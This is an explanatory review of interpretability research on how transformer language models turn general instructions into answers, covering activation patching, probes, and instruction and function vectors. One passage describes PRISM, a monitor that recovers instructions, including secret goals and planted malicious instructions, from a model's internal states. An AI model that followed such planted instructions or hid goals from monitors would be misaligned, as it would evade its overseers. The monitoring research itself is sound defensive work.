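# How language models apply general instructions to specific inputs

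## The question and the tools used to study it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every candidate for what comes next. Most of the models people use have also been trained to follow instructions. A user gives a general statement of what to do (the instruction) and some specific material to apply it to (the input, which some papers call the query), and the model produces a continuation that fits both. How the model gets from the instruction and input to an answer is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks as well as their outputs.

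When the instruction is "Given an adjective, state its antonym" and the input is "tall", a competent model answers "short". If the instruction changes to "Given an adjective, state its comparative form", the correct answer for the same input is "taller". *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) uses these two instructions as a contrastive pair, meaning two tasks that share their inputs and differ only in what the model should do with them.

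A model that answers "short" when asked for the opposite of "tall" and "taller" when asked for the comparative must be using both the instruction and the input. "Tall" and "short" often appear together in ordinary text, but that association alone would lead the model to answer "short" under both instructions. The instruction alone can't determine the answer either, because it names no particular adjective and has to work equally well for "hot" or "generous". Some part of the network must therefore combine the instruction with the input.

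A model can follow an instruction and still get the answer wrong. One that gives "tiny" as the antonym of "tall", for example, has plainly attempted the task but chosen badly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore scored their models both by exact match with the expected word and by what they call instructional accuracy, for which a second language model judged whether an answer was of the right kind, even if it was incorrect. Checks like these have to come before the search for a mechanism inside a model, because failing to find one means very little if the model cannot do the task at all.

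The example raises two questions. Which internal states and components apply a general instruction to a particular input? And do these mechanisms amount to internal rules? Saying that the model applies a rule, "give the opposite", could mean that the network stores a general statement and uses it to produce each answer. This raises an old regress problem, since the network would also need a way to apply the stored rule. Or it could mean only that the network's many antonym answers have one common internal cause. In either case, the explanation has to be general. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the field's guiding question as "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" An account of "tall" and "short" that did not extend to "hot" and "cold" would not answer it.

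### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the antonym instruction the last token is the full stop. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96), and every layer adds something to them. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

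$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and Attn and MLP are the layer's two blocks. Because the blocks only add, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but information added to it persists until another layer removes it, so a component in layer 3 can affect one in layer 20. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities.

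The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and add their results separately. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three matrices fixed in training. It combines them by the formula

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

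The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value vectors of the different positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original design). A query represents the kind of information relevant to its position, and a key represents the kind of information available at its position. Multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product, which is large when the two match. Softmax turns these match scores into weights. If three positions had scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, they would get about 84, 11 and 4 per cent of the weight. The value vectors hold the content to pass on. The head's output is their weighted average, which another matrix converts back to the size of the residual stream. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues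 suspected that large scores would push softmax into a range where training makes hardly any progress.

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it carries. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. An instruction could therefore influence a head either by changing the query, so that the head attends to different positions, or by supplying the content that the head carries forward.

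The other block in each layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies the same transformation to every position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues associate these blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts. These are tendencies rather than fixed roles, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that individual neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things.

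Text-generating transformers mask later positions, so an attention head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. In the example, if the instruction comes first, the residual stream at its full stop is the same whether the next word is "tall" or "hot". MLP blocks move no information between positions, so anything the instruction contributes to the answer must travel through attention heads at "tall" or a later position. The architecture does not determine how much of the computation happens before the input arrives.

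The rest depends on the network's weights, which developers set in stages. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is the same network after further training on instructions paired with responses, written by people or other models. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) notes that this kind of tuning reduces the need for worked examples in the prompt. A base model given a bare instruction may answer it or may write another instruction like it, so it is often safer to give the model a pattern to complete, such as "hot: cold, early: late, tall:". *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a family of openly released models, lists the later stages as supervised fine-tuning on model responses, direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. Bigoulaeva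 and colleagues chose these models because the base and tuned variants are available separately. Comparing variants of one network can show whether tuning creates new mechanisms or changes how the network uses existing ones. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Rewired or Gated?*, using three model families and prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. A result from a tuned model may also not hold for its base version.

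### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to test whether that state causes a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends a procedure with three runs, which would go as follows for the antonym and comparative pair.

1. In the source run, the model processes "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by "tall", and answers "short". The experimenter saves the residual stream at the instruction's full stop, after layer 5, say.
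2. In the destination run, the model processes the comparative instruction followed by "tall", and answers "taller". The experimenter records the logits of both answers.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the comparative prompt again, but after layer 5 the experimenter overwrites the vector at the full stop with the saved one. Everything later in the computation proceeds from the altered state.

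The experimenter then repeats the patched run for other layers, positions or components. Suppose that patching at layer 5 changes the answer from "taller" to "short". The prompt still contains the words "comparative form" and the same input, so the copied vector must carry something about which of the two relations to compute, and later parts of the network must use it. If the model had instead produced "the" or repeated "tall", the result would have shown only that the patch damaged something.

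An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Heads at later positions can still attend to the words "comparative form", which the patch left alone, and the relevant information may be spread over several layers. Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between two sites, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026). Bigoulaeva and colleagues left out the competing instruction. Their destination prompt was a filler token followed by the input, and they copied the state from the last token of the instruction into the filler's position. Any improvement over the unpatched run then has to come from the copied state. This comparison is essential because "tall" on its own may already make "short" slightly more likely.

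Effects are usually partial, so the choice of measure matters. A common measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "short" minus the logit of "taller". If it were −4 in the destination run, +5 in the source run and +2 in the patched run, the patch would have covered six of the nine points between the first two, a large effect. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to accuracy, which doesn't change until one answer overtakes the other. They also warn that it can give a false positive, because a patch that merely disrupts the model will tend to lower the logit of "taller", the answer the model was about to give. That raises the difference without raising the logit of "short". Checking each logit separately guards against this. Bigoulaeva and colleagues relied mainly on the reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 for first place, ½ for second), because a vector with large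 entries can raise every logit at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the measure or the way of altering the prompt could change the conclusions.

Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the processing of the landmark, while patching between prompts that end "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates whatever determines which attribute the model retrieves. The antonym and comparative prompts are like the second pair, because they differ only in the instruction. Patching between them misses any component that detects that an adjective is coming, or that a one-word answer is enough, because it behaves the same in both runs. To trace the input, an experimenter would keep the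 antonym instruction and replace "tall" with "hot".

### Ablation and probes

Ablation disables a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model stops giving antonyms when a certain head is off, its performance depended on that head. This is evidence that the head is necessary, whereas the patch from the antonym run tested whether a state was sufficient to bring the behaviour about. (Patching can test necessity too, if the copied state comes from a prompt that does not produce the behaviour.)

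Neither property implies the other. If a later component needs the outputs of two heads together, removing either head breaks the behaviour, but restoring one while the other stays broken does not bring it back. If either output is enough, removing one head has no effect, and restoring one after both are broken brings the behaviour back. The second arrangement occurs in real models, where "backup" heads become active when the usual head is disabled. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. A head can therefore look much less important under ablation than it is in normal operation.

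Even a successful ablation is ambiguous, because it removes everything the head was doing. The model would also fail to produce antonyms if the head had carried the information that the text is in English. Testing the same ablation on the comparative task helps, since a loss confined to antonyms points to something more specific than general damage. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) also warn in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that setting outputs to zero can put a network into states it never enters in normal use, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it ordinarily works.

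A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains to predict some property from a model's internal states, without intervening on them. For the running example, the experimenter would collect many phrasings of both instructions, save the residual stream at the end of each, and train the probe to tell antonym instructions from comparative ones. High accuracy on phrasings kept out of the training set would show that the states contain information that separates the two but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model uses this information when it answers. The probe might be detecting a trace of the word "antonym" or "opposite" that plays no part in producing "short".

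Experiments show that a model may not use all the information present in its states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke model states into simpler features and compared the features that a probe relied on with those that the model used. Disabling features common to both changed the model's output substantially more often than disabling the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Many of the features that made the probe accurate had little effect on the model's behaviour.

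## How an instruction is summarised inside the model

A model that reads an instruction before its input could work out the task as soon as the instruction ends, and keep the result for whatever input follows. Or it could combine the instruction's words with the input only when the input arrives. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these eager and just-in-time processing, and argue for the first. "Early encoding" is a less ambiguous name for it, since other researchers use "eager" for checking each item of a list against a criterion as the model reads it.

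Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so any information about the task in the state at the instruction's last token must come from the text before the input. It is an open question how much information that state contains and whether the model uses it, since attention heads at the input word "tall" could instead attend directly to the word "antonym" in the instruction.

There is some reason to expect a summary at the full stop. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is the earliest position at which information about the whole sentence is available. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tested how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from the state at a single token, using models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns and adjectives the worst.

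However, models seem to differ in how much they rely on these states. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the states of chosen tokens to zero while a model answered questions. In GPT-2's later layers, performance stayed high when almost everything except the full stops and question mark was zeroed, and collapsed when only those tokens were zeroed. In a DeepSeek model, the punctuation tokens were enough to keep performance high only in the first and last layers. In a Gemma model, they were enough in three layers but weren't necessary in any of those three. This variation matters because the main evidence about instructions comes from a single model family.

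### The state at the instruction's last token

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the 1B and 7B models from that family, OLMo-2 (about one and seven billion parameters), each in a base version, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after direct preference optimisation. Besides the antonym and comparative pair, they built a second contrasting pair, in which one instruction is to name an animal's typical colour and the other is to say whether it can fly. They added four tasks from BigBench, a public collection of tests for language models: judging whether a sentence correctly interprets a metaphor, deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting the objects in a sentence, and picking the sarcastic one of two statements.

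In the patching experiment, Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied the state at the instruction's last token into a prompt with only a filler token in place of the instruction. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, as expected if the copied state carries the task, and the largest gains were concentrated in particular layers. They call the copied states instruction vectors. Earlier work had found comparable summaries, known as function vectors, at the last token of the whole prompt, by which point the model has also processed the input.

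The gains are small. In the 1B model after supervised fine-tuning, the best result for antonyms was an average rise of 0.14 in reciprocal rank, which has a maximum of 1. Moving the answer from far down the ranking to first place on about one input in seven, with no change on the others, would produce the same rise. The best result for "can it fly" in the same model was 0.06. On the BigBench tasks, the two tuned 1B models gained at most 0.01, although the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning gained 0.14 on sarcasm. Some BigBench logits rose much more, but the ranks did not improve to match.

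The state at the last token carries some usable information about the task, most clearly for the two adjective instructions, but usually not enough to produce the answer by itself. The summary may be incomplete, or the network may normally use it together with the states of the instruction's other words, which the filler prompt lacks. The patching by Bigoulaeva and colleagues supports early encoding only in the sense that a partial summary exists before the input arrives. They did not delete the state from an ordinary run to see whether the model could still do the task, so their results don't show that the model depends on it.

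The probing results are stronger, though subject to the usual limits of probes. The researchers had a language model rephrase each instruction 200 times, varying syntax and style, and saved the state at the end of each version. A linear probe, which divides the states by flat boundaries, identified the task with more than 98 per cent accuracy on versions it was not trained on. When the researchers reduced the states to two dimensions, the antonym and comparative instructions overlapped, so the boundary between them must depend on further dimensions. The probe could identify the task in both base and tuned models, so tuning did not create the distinction between tasks.

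### Superadditivity

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also patched two layers at once. For "can it fly" in the 1B models, copying the states from layers 3 and 7 together, or from layers 3 and 4, improved the rank of the correct answer much more than copying any of these layers alone. (Layers are numbered from 0, so the 1B models have layers 0 to 15.) The researchers call the effect superadditive. If $f$ is the improvement from a patch, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the states at two layers, then

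$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Two patches at the same position can both matter, even though the second overwrites the first, because heads at the input's tokens can read from the filler's position at every layer. After the patch at layer 3, that position holds some information about the instruction. After the patch at layer 7, it holds the state from the original run, including whatever the layers in between added from the instruction's other words. The network could not have rebuilt this later state from the earlier one, because the filler prompt doesn't contain those words.

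Superadditivity is a problem for any method that tests components one at a time. Suppose that patching layer 3 alone improves the score by 0.01, layer 7 alone by 0.01, and both together by 0.05. Adding the separate results gives 0.02 and leaves 0.03 unexplained. A researcher who tested only layer 3 would conclude that it hardly matters, even though it adds 0.04 when layer 7 is also patched. Starting from the full patch and removing one layer at a time overstates the effects instead, because removing either layer lowers the score by 0.04, and the two losses add up to 0.08, more than the whole effect.

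A circuit is usually drawn as a graph in which arrows run from one component to the next. Such a graph can include a component that needs two inputs at once, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it cannot represent such a case. A search fails here if it scores each arrow separately and discards those with low scores, as much circuit discovery does.

The effect does not appear in every task. In the tuned 1B models, all ten of the best one- or two-layer patches for each animal task combine two different layers. For antonyms after supervised fine-tuning, however, layer 3 alone did as well as the best pair, and the best set of three layers did no better. The statistical test behind the general claim is also lenient. It checks only whether the inequality held for each sample and counts ties as holding, so a pair of layers that did nothing would pass.

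Reciprocal rank can also make additive effects look like an interaction. Suppose each of two patches alone lifts the answer from 100th place to 10th, a gain of 0.09, and the two together lift it to first, a gain of 0.99. The patches might still have contributed equally and independently to the logit. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern in the logits, which largely resolves this concern.

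The full instruction for "Can it fly" is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." A copied state that carried only the second sentence would raise the rank of both "yes" and "no", and so of the correct answer. The improvement in rank therefore doesn't show that the copied state carried anything about flight.

### From the summary to the answer

If the parts of the summary interact, patching one component after another is a poor way to find out what the network does with it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore devised a method that involves no intervention. It relies on the fact that a network's nonlinear parts behave linearly for one fixed input. Take an MLP block with the common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. Once the input is fixed, so is the set of entries that become zero, and the block reduces to a product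 of matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2 D W_1 x$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the block's two weight matrices, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each entry that passes and a 0 for each that doesn't. We can treat the rescaling steps similarly and take the attention weights from the run.

1. Run the model on the full prompt and replace every nonlinear step with its linear stand-in. The final logits are now a sum of contributions, each belonging to one path from a token of the prompt to the output.
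2. Cut down the number of paths. With $H$ heads there are $2(H+1)$ routes through every layer, because a vector can stay at its position or move through any one head, and can then pass through the MLP block or around it. The researchers kept only the attention links in which a head attends most strongly to the position in question.
3. Convert the contribution of each remaining path into logits, and keep the path if the correct answer ranks in the top 100.
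4. Count the surviving paths that start at each token, and record which heads they pass through.

The stand-ins are valid only for that input and others very close to it, and the method ignores any information carried by weaker attention links. The researchers traced paths only in the 1B models because of limited memory.

The instruction's last token had the most surviving paths of the positions examined, for every contrasting task except "can it fly". By chance, the number of paths should fall steadily from the first token to the last, because tokens near the start of a prompt have more routes to the end. When the researchers repeated the analysis for the adjective tasks with the two or three strongest links per head, the peak for the antonym task moved back one token, to the end of the word "antonym". They suggest this is because antonyms are more open-ended than comparatives. A simpler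 possibility is that later layers get some of their information from the word itself, as they would without any summary.

In the "can it fly" task, the first full stop had more surviving paths than the final one. By the first full stop the model has a complete instruction, and the second sentence only specifies the form of the answer. The heads active on paths from the first full stop also resembled those at the end of the colour instruction, while those at the final full stop were markedly different. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as a sign that the model summarises an instruction as soon as it is complete, even if more instruction text follows. An earlier token has more paths available, which may account for part of the difference in path counts. But if they are right, the patching experiment copied the less important of the two summaries for this task, which could help explain the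 small gain.

They then used Jaccard similarity to compare the heads on paths from the last token of the antonym and comparative instructions. This is the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in at least one, so 1 means the tasks use the same heads and 0 means they share none.

| 1B model | Links followed per head | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
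| Base | 1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Base | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Base | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Preference optimisation | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Preference optimisation | 2 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Preference optimisation | 3 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The first layers use nearly the same heads for both instructions, and later layers differ more. Bigoulaeva and colleagues interpret this as two stages. First, general-purpose components in the early layers build a summary of any instruction. The summary then determines which components the later layers use for the task. They say instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors". On this view, the summary of "state its antonym" routes the computation through components that can supply the information that "short" is the opposite of "tall",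 but does not contain that information itself.

The pattern is consistent with this reading but doesn't establish it. Some of the early overlap may arise because the token is a full stop in both prompts, although the next token is also the same in both and its early heads overlap less. The later differences depend heavily on how many links the method follows from each head. In the model after preference optimisation, the overlap in layers 6 to 9 is 0.29 with one link per head and 0.70 with two. The method also counts a path only if it favours the correct answer. The correct answers differ between the tasks ("short" in one, "taller" in the other), so the heads would differ somewhat even if nothing were being selected. A direct test would swap one summary for the other in a full prompt and check whether the later heads change accordingly.

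Bigoulaeva and colleagues' claim about tuning is harder to accept as it stands. They argue that base models already build the summaries, but that instruction tuning is "indispensable" for the summaries to select circuits. The middle layers offer some support. With two or three links per head, the base model uses almost the same heads for both tasks in these layers, while the tuned models separate them. In layers 10 to 15 with two links, however, the base model separates the tasks more than either tuned model does. Patching was also not clearly more effective in the tuned models. In the 7B models, the best patch for antonyms raised reciprocal rank by 0.10 in the base version, 0.08 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.10 after preference optimisation. Base models evidently can make some use of the summary. Tuning seems to change which layers and heads use it, but two adjective tasks in a 1B model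 are too little evidence to show that tuning adds a new ability.

### The depth at which the instruction's words stop mattering

In a different patching experiment, reported in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) patched the model's state at the instruction's own words. They used three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt lists "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" and asks for the value of "glyph", while the contrasting prompt asks for "fruit". Another task asks for the first or last letter of a given word, and a third asks who wanted to go to a certain place. At each layer in turn, the researchers copied the model's state at the changed word from one prompt into the other and recorded the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model switched to the other prompt's answer.

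The flip rate from patching the changed word was high from the earliest layers up to a certain depth, then fell to nearly zero. Pola and Balasubramanian located the drop by fitting a step to each curve, with one average before it and one after, and called the boundary the onset. They interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. After the onset, patching the last token of the prompt began to change answers, though less often than patching the changed word in earlier layers. By then, other positions must hold the information the model needs from the changed word.

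This is compatible with a summary, but it is not evidence for or against early encoding, which concerns the order in which the model processes the parts of a prompt. The onset measures depth in the network. In these prompts, the material to work on comes before the instruction, so the model has already processed it when it reaches the word "glyph". The experiment also did not patch the tokens between the changed word and the end of the prompt, where a summary at a punctuation mark would be.

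Pola and Balasubramanian also joined their tasks into two-step problems, such as finding the value of a field and returning its first letter. The onset stayed at about the same depth, and they infer that a more complex procedure does not push the instruction deeper into the network. But the changed word still only selects the field, as in the simple version, so there was little reason for its onset to move. In their control experiment, patching words before the instruction never changed an answer, but it could not have, because the two prompts, and therefore the model's states, are identical up to the instruction.

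### Recovering instructions from a model's states

If models keep summaries of their instructions, it should be possible to read the instructions back. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to do this, intended to monitor AI agents for instructions hidden in the documents they process. The system saves the residual stream at layer 16 of the target model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the last 128 tokens of its response to a prompt. A second copy of the same model, with a small number of added trainable weights, receives these states instead of text and lists the instructions in the prompt. This copy was trained first on about 280,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning, in which another language model rewarded correct items and penalised invented ones.

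On 1,000 test prompts of kinds absent from the training data, the lists covered 76.7 per cent of the actual instructions on average. About 2 per cent of the listed items had no support in the prompt or the response. For ordinary single-task requests, coverage was 97.7 per cent and only 0.2 per cent of items were unsupported. Coverage was 64.6 per cent for prompts that gave the model a secret goal and 68.5 per cent for prompts with a malicious instruction planted in a document.

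Part of this success comes from the response itself, which often makes the request obvious. GPT-5.5, given only the response text and no internal states, covered 59 per cent. Gressel and colleagues also extracted the states again, keeping the response the same but blocking its attention to the prompt, and PRISM's coverage fell from 76.7 to 53.8 per cent. Most of the loss was in constraints and secret goals, which a response need not reveal. Attention therefore appears to keep bringing information about the instructions forward from the prompt as a model writes. The researchers consider the comparison rough because PRISM was never trained on states extracted this way.

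The experiment does not show whether the attention goes to a summary at the end of the instruction or to the instruction's individual words. PRISM reads states from well after the model has taken in both instruction and input, so early and late encoding could produce the same list. Recovering an instruction also does not show that the model uses it. PRISM recovered 61.5 per cent of the harmful instructions in a set of requests that Qwen3.5-9B never carried out.

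## How the task is represented when the answer is produced

Researchers first looked for task representations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Their prompts conveyed the task only through examples. After "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:", a model answers "Cairo", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning.

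Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single vector could replace the examples in a prompt. They saved the residual stream at the last token, partway up the network, and patched it into a run that contained only a new input. To keep the new input's answer out of the vector, they ended the original prompt with a dummy input. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without the patch, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

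Hendel and colleagues also patched a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, 95 per cent of the answers were correct "-ing" forms. For two other pairs of tasks, the figures were 77 and 78 per cent. Heads in the layers above the patch could still attend to the examples, so those layers must have relied mainly on the vector, which they called a task vector. Because it is a copy of the whole residual stream, it doesn't show which components put the task there.

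### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the task to particular attention heads. The steps below show the procedure for countries and capitals in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads each.

1. Collect prompts with ten correct examples on which the model gives the right capital. Record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts. The prompts end with different countries, so information about any one country tends to average out, while whatever the prompts share remains. Write $\bar a_{\ell j}^{t}$ for the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$.
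2. Shuffle the answers, as in "Japan: Paris, Chile: Tokyo, France: Santiago, Egypt:". The examples no longer show a consistent relation, so the model gives "Cairo" a lower probability.
3. Run a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The change in the probability of the correct answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

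4. Average this effect over many shuffled prompts and many tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads on the country prompts. The sum is the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{t}$$

If a shuffled prompt gave "Cairo" a probability of 0.20, and replacing one head's output raised it to 0.26, that head's effect would be 0.06. The set of heads $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. They carry the task in their outputs, unlike filter heads, which encode a criterion in their query vectors.

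When Todd and colleagues added the vector at layer 9 while GPT-J processed a prompt containing only a country's name, the model produced the capital 83.2 per cent of the time, counting only countries it got right with ten examples. Adding the vector raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, though accuracy for the past tense reached only 19.7 per cent. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the vector added it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

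The vector may produce capitals largely by making all of them more likely, while the word "Netherlands" determines which one the model picks. When passed directly through the model's final matrix, the vector favours capitals, with Moscow, Bangkok and Paris at the top. To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues constructed other vectors that favoured the same 100 tokens in the same proportions. These reached 58.1 per cent for capitals but only 4.8 per cent for antonyms, where the real function vector reached 48.2. A list of likely answers could therefore explain much of the effect for capitals but hardly any for antonyms. Function vectors also have little effect in late layers, where promoting certain words should still work, so the later layers apparently have to process the vector to produce the answer.

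Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports related evidence from 12 tasks in six models. The logit lens applies a model's final matrix to the states of earlier layers to see which answer they would produce. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, adding a vector produced correct answers more than 10 per cent of the time, although the correct answer was hardly ever among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer. A small trained network could recover the answer in five of those ten.

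This comparison used the model's states from before the vector was added, which makes the result less surprising. The vector may have started a computation that the model wasn't already doing. When Nadaf applied the lens after adding the vector, the answer became much easier to read in Mistral models, but hardly at all in Llama and Gemma models. The prompts also named the task, as in "antonym(tall) =", so the vectors may have strengthened a task representation that the model already had. These vectors were differences between average residual streams with and without examples, so the findings may not apply to vectors made by summing head outputs.

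*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that when a prompt contains several examples, the single task vector they produce is a linear combination of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. For each example, they extracted a function vector while letting the last token attend only to that example and the input. A weighted sum of these vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). It also reproduced most of the full vector's effect on answers.

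The weights depend partly on how informative an example is. "Singapore: Singapore", for instance, is ambiguous because it fits both naming the capital and copying the input. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the function vector heads attended more to the clear ones. This preference disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples' key vectors with those of clear examples from other prompts. The preference was stronger when the examples could attend to one another, which suggests that the model partly resolves the ambiguity before the last token collects information from the examples.

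### Vectors from written instructions

A written instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" contains no examples to add up, and no answers to shuffle. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, therefore needed a new baseline for step 2. They replaced the instruction with text of about the same length and probability under the model that gave no information about the task. They did this in three ways:

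- sequences of tokens sampled from the model itself, which read as gibberish;
- fragments of Wikipedia text, such as "A major German defensive position";
- instructions for other tasks, such as "Create a plural from this".

An instruction for another task still signals that there is a task, so this baseline helps isolate information about which task it is. With the other two baselines, a head can score well just by signalling that there is a task. The choice of baseline made little difference to which heads scored highest, and Davidson and colleagues averaged over all three.

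The experiments used 50 datasets, with instructions written by a larger model, and kept the five instructions that worked best for each task. Each vector was built from the top 20 attention heads and added a third of the way up the network, in prompts with no instruction. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent. The instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 83 and 85 per cent with the instructions in the prompt, so the vector recovers much of the benefit but not all. It worked much less well in the base 8B model, where a third of the way up was a poor place to add it.

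Unlike instruction vectors, these are taken from positions after the input. Their success therefore shows that the model has a compact representation of a written task by that point, but not whether it had one earlier.

Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models. In three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B), accuracy was close to that of the tuned versions given the same vectors. In the smaller Llama-3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative. So at least some base models can already carry out a task when given a suitable vector, but they do less well at deriving that vector from an instruction. This counts against Bigoulaeva and colleagues' view that the summary cannot select circuits without tuning. Within the OLMo-2 family, vectors extracted from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning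 and again after preference optimisation, but the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

### Whether instructions and examples produce the same representation

Davidson and colleagues conclude that prompts with examples and prompts with instructions use different, partly overlapping mechanisms. If both led to one shared representation of a task such as "country to capital", that representation should depend on the same attention heads in both cases. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both base and tuned versions.

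The overlap is small but well above chance. The 3B model has 672 heads and the 8B model has 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. The cut-off of 20 is also somewhat arbitrary, particularly for instructions, whose effect is spread more thinly across heads.

Davidson and colleagues also report that vectors built from the instruction heads' average outputs on examples mostly lost less accuracy than vectors built from the example heads' average outputs on instructions. To explain this, they measured the causal indirect effect of each set of heads in both settings. The table gives the average effects in percentage points of probability.

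| Model | Example heads, with examples | Instruction heads, with examples | Example heads, with instructions | Instruction heads, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

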